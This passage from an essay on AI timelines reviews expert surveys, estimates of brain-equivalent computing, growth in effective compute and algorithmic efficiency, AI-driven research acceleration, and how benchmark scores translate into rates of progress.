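| Grows at a constant 5 points every 20 years | 380 | 2392 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 86 | 2098 |
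| Doubles every 10 years | 43 | 2055 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 22 | 2034 |
| Doubles every 3 years | 13 | 2025 |

The 2012 answers don't show that any of these doubling times was right. A subfield that doubled its share every five years would have made half its progress in the last five years of the twenty, and a veteran ought to have noticed. But nobody could measure the share. The percentages were impressions, probably based on what programs could usefully do, so a program that was useless at both 1% and 4% would seem to have made no progress.

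The computing power available to researchers had grown roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2012. Extending "current rates of progress" for 372 years therefore also assumes 18.6 more such periods, or about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing. Human-level AI seems unlikely to need that much, since evolution produced human intelligence with far less. So either computing power had contributed almost nothing to the first 5%, or researchers would later report much larger percentages.

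Another problem was that Hanson assumed that the subfields progressed separately and that human-level AI required most of them to reach human level. Language models instead improved in many subfields at once. Cardie gave the most optimistic answer among respondents whose subfields still had progress to make, but even her 20% implied that machines would not reach human level in language until around 2093. Hanson's calculation has been more accurate for robotics, where robot hands are still clumsier than human ones, although Dollar's estimate of under 1% for grasping no longer looks right.

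### The same question in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same question, but had each answer for the period since they entered their area, even if that was recent. From 107 usable answers, AI Impacts calculated a median wait of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure.

Hanson suggested an explanation in an email in February 2020: he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts checked, and experience did make a large difference:

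| Time in the area | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

We would expect this pattern if progress were speeding up. Suppose a subfield is 40% of the way to human level and that share doubles every ten years, so it was 20% ten years ago and 10% twenty years ago. A researcher with twenty years' experience has seen the subfield cover 30 of the remaining 90 points, or a third, and at that average rate expects it to need another 40 years. A researcher with ten years' experience has seen it cover 20 of 80 points, or a quarter, and expects it to need another 30. If the doubling continues, it will reach human level in about 13 years. Both researchers are too pessimistic, and the more experienced one is further off because their average includes more of the slow years.

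The pattern could also arise because newcomers overrate what has happened since they arrived, as AI Impacts mentions. In 2016 nobody could tell which explanation was right. The last ten years support the first explanation, but only for one field in one decade, which isn't a reason to trust newcomers in general.

### Surveys of dates

Most surveys ask for a date directly. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 attendees, most of whom expected human-level AI within a few decades. Such attendees are likely to be hopeful about the subject, unlike the AI@50 audience, 41% of whom had answered "Never". In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts. The median respondent saw an even chance that, by some year between 2040 and 2050, a machine would be able to do most human jobs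 at least as well as a typical person.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a stricter standard in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They repeated the survey in 2022, and in 2023 they widened it to six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another team's 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers.

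| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The "median" dates in the table are the years in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so the combined date is 2040 even though neither of them gives a 50% chance by that year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

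The wording of the question matters at least as much. Half the respondents in 2023 named a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. The questions are logically equivalent, but the first group gave an even chance within 17 years and the second within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they average the results. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still informative because they used the same mix of questions both times, but the date of 2047 would have been very different if they had used only one version.

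### Tasks and occupations

The dates in the table's two columns are also much further apart than they should be. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was larger in the earlier surveys. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

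Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the questions differed in ways that may explain it:

- Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular difficult jobs may have pushed their dates back.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.
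- Although the instructions asked respondents to consider only what would be feasible, some may have thought about when employers would actually replace people.
- Only the question about tasks asked them to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

A forecast that shifts by most of a lifetime when one word in the question changes can't be based on a firm view of how much work is left. A third of the respondents in 2016 said they had thought only a little or very little about when such machines would arrive.

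The 2023 respondents most often named "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, which include their own, as likely to be automated last. These made up 91 of the answers. Within three years, however, language models had taken over much of the programming.

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Grace and her colleagues also asked about smaller achievements, so some of the forecasts can be checked before 2061. The 2016 survey covered 32 of these achievements, and respondents thought 20 would probably happen within ten years. Below are some of those with a fairly clear outcome.

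| Milestone | Even chance by, according to the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Write code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list | 2024 | Language models could do it by 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | By 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | By 2026 at the latest |
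| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, including choosing what to prove | About 2060 | Largely in 2026, though people still pose many of the questions |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots missed the date |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | Robots missed the date |

The respondents predicted progress in games well, but they expected AI to handle everyday writing and code a little later than it did, and mathematics decades later. They expected robots too soon. These errors reflect a fallacy Melanie Mitchell described, which is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines and what is hard for people is hard for machines. A researcher who finds folding a shirt trivial and proving a new theorem very hard will tend to expect machines to fold shirts first.

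Experts continued to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics for the next eight years. In 2023 respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that respondents to a fourth survey, which reached more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, put the date at about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Experts on a 2025 panel had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%.

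### Who answers

Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, so they may not have been typical. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how Grace tried to get a representative group. She wrote to about 20,000 authors individually, paid respondents, and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong opinions little reason to volunteer. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

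Some bias remains, and part of it makes the surveyed dates somewhat later than a representative sample would have given. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and they expected human-level machines sooner. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74. By 2023 the gap between Asia and everywhere else was 11 years.

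A larger problem is that respondents know how to train models but get almost no practice at forecasting events decades away. In 2023 they had a median of five years' experience in their area, so they had mostly seen the successes of deep learning and little of the decades when neural networks disappointed people. Hanson's veterans had the opposite background, and neither group could tell from experience whether the recent pace would last.

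### Panels in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a panel set up by AAAI, an American AI association, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods, not dates, so a respondent who expected somebody to find better methods within two years could have given the same answer. Critics of the industry nevertheless often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. It does show that most of these respondents agreed with McCarthy, nineteen years after AI@50, that new ideas were needed.

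*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the most recent dates from a large panel, collected in April and May 2026. Its experts include AI scientists, economists and people in industry. They forecast the arrival of a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, said 2047.

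Those dates assume that the system arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 80% × 50% = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The panellists were also asked when a majority of them will agree that the system has arrived. Judging by current arguments about AGI, that could take years after the system appears, so they may expect the system itself before the headline date of 2050.

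Forecasters on the website Metaculus, using a different definition, gave much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that their median estimate had once been 50 years away.

Short-term forecasts can help show which group deserves more weight. Experts on the panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though someone who assumed that their six-month predictions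 would take six to eighteen months to come true would have done well. Todd, who had argued in a 2025 article that AGI might well arrive by 2030, found that his own forecasts had also mostly been too slow.

A panel that repeatedly underestimates progress over the next year has probably also allowed for too little progress in its dates for the 2040s. The misses don't prove that those dates are too late, because most of them concern test scores and company revenue, and most forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic growth by now.

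Researchers are also changing their minds about how fast they want AI to advance. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

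### Why the dates moved so fast

The combined date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Individuals' views were less settled than the small earlier change suggests. *Forecasting AI Progress* contacted participants from 2016 again in 2019, just before language models began to improve quickly, and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

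The obvious cause of the drop in 2023 is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, followed by GPT-4. The wider pool of respondents doesn't seem to explain it, because Grace and colleagues checked and found no notable effect. Oddly, forecasts for particular tasks barely changed. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents evidently didn't base their date for AI doing everything on their dates for individual tasks. ChatGPT seems to have changed their general impression of where the field was going much more than their forecasts for tasks such as folding laundry.

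Averaging the answers also makes the date unstable. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or two percentage points a year. On a curve this flat, a moderate change of opinion can shift the 50% date considerably. If the average respondent raises the chance for a given year by about twenty points, the date moves a decade earlier.

Small groups that often publish forecasts have changed their estimates even faster, in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before it appeared. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows his median moving to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and the end of 2030 by January 2026, though he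 didn't always mean quite the same milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Three months later they made their largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. All of them now think it will probably come in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all white-collar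 work before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, such as extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

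The size of the change depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2, which would justify a much smaller change. The forecasters also want an industry-wide pause, and an early date helps their case for one. In their favour, they moved their dates later throughout 2025, when the evidence seemed to support doing so, and they publish their models for others to check.

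*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) likewise reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because forecasters read one another and rely on much of the same data, including METR's trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. If that data is misleading, their forecasts will probably all be wrong.

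## Computing power, algorithms and effort put in

Forecasters can move their dates by decades on little more than an impression, but the resources put into AI are easier to count. The results of the early decades look meagre against Brooks's estimate of a million person-years of work. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought computing power mattered more than effort. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI had made so little progress because its programs had run on weak computers for thirty years.

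### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In the 1950s the main AI laboratories had some of the largest computers in the world, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of 1 MIPS. For most of the 1970s they used PDP-10s, which provided just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought $100,000 Vax computers that ran at 1 MIPS, and by the middle of the decade individual researchers had $10,000 workstations that were about as fast.

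Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. AI researchers benefited by getting cheaper and more numerous machines, so a typical AI program had hardly more computing power in 1990 than in 1960. After 1990, the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec thought this was why machines had suddenly begun to read text, recognise speech and drive cross-country.

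His best evidence is chess, because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the freeze. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800, an infant's level, to over 2,700. The number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings. That is roughly 80 rating points per doubling, enough for a program to score about 61% against a version one doubling behind. Programmers also found better ways to evaluate positions, so the gains didn't come from computing power alone.

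If computing power was the bottleneck, though, sponsors could have pooled the money for many small machines and bought one very large one. They mostly didn't, partly because leading researchers thought the machines were good enough. McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, wrote that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls him joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

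We can compare the two views using language models. A model with 100 million adjustable numbers is tiny by current standards, but it needs about 200 million operations to produce one word. A 1-MIPS computer didn't have enough memory to hold such a model, and even with enough it would have taken more than three minutes per word. Training the model on ten billion words would have taken about 190,000 years. The only method that has produced machines with general abilities therefore could not have worked on the computers McCarthy considered adequate. This doesn't prove him wrong, because somebody may yet write a program that needs far less computation.

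### How much computing a brain does

Moravec also tried to work out how much computing power would be enough. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job:

1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects edges and motion at every point. That is ten million detections a second.
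2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it takes 1,000 MIPS to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

By this estimate, a 1-MIPS computer running nonstop from 1960 to 1990 would have done about as much computing as a brain does in ten seconds.

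Moravec checked his figure for the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that fraction and a three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

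The third step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec's estimates also changed. In his late-1970s essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of one million and thought engineers could close it in ten years. If he was comparing brains with the 1-MIPS machines in his laboratory, he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold by 1998.

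Other methods give much larger numbers:

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | An efficient program that does the brain's job | 10¹⁴ |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | Signals passing between neurons | About 10¹⁷ |
| Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | A simulation of every neuron's firing | About 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | A simulation that includes the brain's chemistry | About 10²⁵ |
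| Joseph Carlsmith, 2020 | Enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software | Probably 10¹⁵ or less |

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. Estimates differ mostly because people wanted the computer to do different things. Getting the same results as a brain by other means takes far less computing power than simulating every neuron, just as an aeroplane can fly without copying a bird's muscles. Carlsmith compared several methods in a report for Open Philanthropy and still gave almost a 10% chance that the true requirement is above 10²¹ operations per second.

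In the 1990s, Moravec predicted that computers with 10¹⁴ instructions a second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. His forecast was close. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. However, the card is only part of a computer and does a narrower range of operations than Moravec had in mind.

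### Counting better algorithms as extra computing

A program can also improve because someone finds a better method. Researchers measure such gains by how much less computing it takes to reach the same performance. A method that needs half as much has the same effect as doubling the number of computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, multiplies the number of operations actually used in training by this gain and calls the result effective compute (*The least understood driver of AI progress*).

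Suppose training compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor e. Effective compute then grows by

c × e.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also grows sixfold a year, effective compute, which is the product of the two, would grow thirtyfold a year, or 27,000-fold in three years. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions are compared using logarithms, and efficiency would account for about 53% of the growth (log 6 ÷ log 30).

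| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 0% |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 30% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 71% |

Nobody knows which row is right, although people have tried to find out for more than a decade. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace examined chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, logic puzzles, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, physics simulations, and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, so counting only hardware would have missed roughly a third to a half of the progress, even before the boom in neural networks. The gains from algorithms mostly came in small steps.

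*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much computing it took to train a network to recognise objects in photographs as well as a well-known 2012 network did. By 2019, it took 44 times less than in 2012. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient. Together, the two gains would amount to a 484-fold improvement.

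Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 language models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Newer models usually have both more computing power and better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. To isolate the effect of computing power, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same training recipe within each family and varied the amount of computing power. On average, multiplying computing power by 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*) added 0.168 points on the capability scale.

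The best models, however, were gaining 0.297 points a year beyond what their computing could explain. To get those points from computing alone, developers would have needed

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much each year. Everything depends on the slope, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Allowing for this and for ordinary statistical error, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50, which covers the whole table above. Sixfold is a reasonable middle estimate and no more than that.

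### Where the efficiency comes from

Epoch AI's best guess is even higher, at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At that rate, a model released in 2025 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, from 2019, though the designs of the two networks are not very different.

Better data probably explains much of the gap. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web, but now they filter it carefully and add text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Comparisons like this overstate the progress in methods because they leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

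The other explanation is that some inventions save more computing at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the design most language researchers used before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The paper extends such trends to the size of recent training runs and estimates a total gain of more than 20,000-fold since the LSTM. Most of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better way of dividing computing between the size of the network and the amount of text. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the last five powers of ten are extrapolation.

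If this is right, c and e are not really separate. Someone who invented the transformer and never built a bigger computer would have gained relatively little from it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how large the distortion might be. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company also used its new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain from methods alone is 2.5-fold. The difference is modest over one year, but it could be very large over a decade in which compute grows a millionfold.

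AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders have had to guess how much computing each model used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some of these figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan concludes that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better algorithms. Grok 4, a rival model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic was building better models a year later with less than a fifth of the computing.

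Much of this improvement came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Three successive Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were almost equally good at predicting text, but Radar Digital reports that each scored higher than the one before on Anthropic's index of abilities. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain. Ho and colleagues' method captures such gains only partly, because they had no comparable data on how much computing power companies use after pretraining.

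Kaplan's disclosure covers only one company and is qualified by the word "most". Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A brain also still uses far less computation. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years, a hundredth of 10²⁶, although evolution had already done a great deal of preparatory work.

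According to Epoch AI (October 2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Companies use these chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as for training, so chip sales can grow quickly while the largest training runs grow slowly. But the largest runs can't keep growing faster than the world's computing capacity forever. If the largest run used 1% of that capacity and grew fivefold a year while capacity grew 2.6-fold, the run would need all of the world's capacity after seven years.

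### Money and the supply of ideas

McCarthy thought shortage of money was only a secondary reason the 1956 plan failed. His diagnosis implied that money would also be secondary over the next fifty years, because if the field needed an Einstein, a larger grant would not have produced one on schedule. The Rockefeller Foundation's $7,500 grant for Dartmouth is worth about $90,000 today. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about $90,000 every minute and a bit. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

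McCarthy was probably right about his own time. Spending $10 billion on AI in 1975 or 2006 would have achieved little, because nobody knew a method that reliably turned money into general ability. Once researchers had such a method, money became a serious constraint. Sponsors who refused to fund a huge machine in the 1970s may still have slowed the search for one, as Moravec's argument implies.

Whether more researchers would have helped depends partly on how quickly ideas become harder to find, as they do in most fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held steady only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

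For AI, economists and forecasters summarise this with a number, r. Davidson gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year, or about 2.6 doublings, while research effort, counting people and their computers, grows fourfold, or 2 doublings. Then r is 1.3, meaning each doubling of effort produces 1.3 doublings of efficiency. If efficiency only doubles each year with the same growth in effort, r is 0.5. In both cases, yearly gains would shrink if the field stopped expanding. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, as one would expect when estimates of e range from almost nothing to fiftyfold.

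### AI's share of the research

The value of r matters more if AI does the research. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates even without new chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and progress keeps slowing. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, in a report listed under *AI software progress*, adds that a million AI researchers might be unable to divide up the work and combine the results.

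Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, but programming is only part of research. METR (2026) considered a case in which Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code as before. If they used to spend half their time coding, their total output would rise about 2.8-fold (8^0.5) under a standard economic formula. This assumes that a line of code is as good as before and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

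Technical staff gave lower figures when METR surveyed them in May 2026. The median respondent thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. But people are poor judges of these effects. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

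A researcher who works faster still has to wait for experiments to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. But a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computing power too, and if that also grows 2.8-fold, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.8. Tadepalli thinks this happened at Anthropic. Allowing for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the company's recent acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

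The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that AI may not have caused the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the programming. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because of the same technique. AI is clearly speeding up some of the work, but outsiders can't tell whether it has made the whole field a little faster or nearly twice as fast, because most of the evidence that could settle this is secret. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

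### From pace to distance

Progress in AI's first fifty years looks slow for the number of people who worked on it, but quite respectable for the computing power they had. Many capable people spent decades on programs that, if Moravec was even roughly right, ran with less computing power than an insect's brain. The hardware available to a typical program hardly changed for thirty of those years, which helps explain why the results could still seem meagre in 2006.

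Inputs are much less useful for estimating how far there is to go. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation machines now need for tasks they could already do. It can't show how much they would need for a task no machine has done, because there is no earlier figure to compare. To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster needs a target level of computing power, and the brain's is the only proposed target with a physical basis. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates of it differ by a factor of 1,000. When computers doubled in power every two years, that moved the forecast date by twenty years. With training compute growing fivefold a year, it moves the date by a little over four, so the disagreement matters less than it used to.

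But enough computing power would not by itself produce human-level AI. In 2005 BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, performed more than 10¹⁴ operations a second, which Moravec thought was enough for a human mind. The laboratory used it mainly for physics, including simulations of nuclear weapons. None of the researchers who met at Dartmouth the following summer would have known what program to run on it to achieve human-level AI.

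## Performance measured over time

Researchers can measure AI progress by what programs do instead of what goes into them, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To find a rate of progress, they test each new model on the benchmark, record the best score so far, and divide the gain by the time it took. This rate depends heavily on how they express the gain.

### From scores to rates

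In July 2025 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist days or weeks to solve. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

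These two scores give at least three different rates:

- The best score rose by 93 percentage points, or 6.6 points a month.
- The share of problems that the best model missed fell from 95% to 2.4%, halving about every 2.6 months.
- The odds of solving a problem (the share solved divided by the share missed) rose from 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1, doubling about every month and a half.

If the odds had grown by the same factor in each of four equal intervals over the fourteen months, the scores would have been 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98%. People who followed the percentage would have seen it rise slowly, then jump, then level off, and some would have said that AI progress had stalled, even though the odds were still growing at the same rate.

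Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree represents the same change in temperature. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from 0% to 1% would matter far more than going from 50% to 51%. Lewis accepts that scores usually rank models correctly, but doubts that they show how much better one model is than another, which anyone who calls progress fast or slow needs to know.

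Scores can also be too high because questions have leaked. If a question and its answer are on the web, a model may have been trained on them and can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Epoch AI keeps FrontierMath's problems private for this reason, although OpenAI, which paid for much of the work, can see many of them. Epoch AI withheld some problems even from OpenAI, and a model that scores 97.6% can have failed very few of those. Leaks therefore probably explain little of this result, though they could explain much of a 60% score on a public test.

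### Forty years of chess

Chess has a better scale than most tests. The Elo system, which chess organisations use, calculates ratings from the results of games. A player's expected score against an opponent is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's, and a draw counts as half a win. Equal players each expect 50%, and a player who is 200 points stronger expects 76%. Another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten at any level, so equal gains have the same meaning everywhere on the scale.

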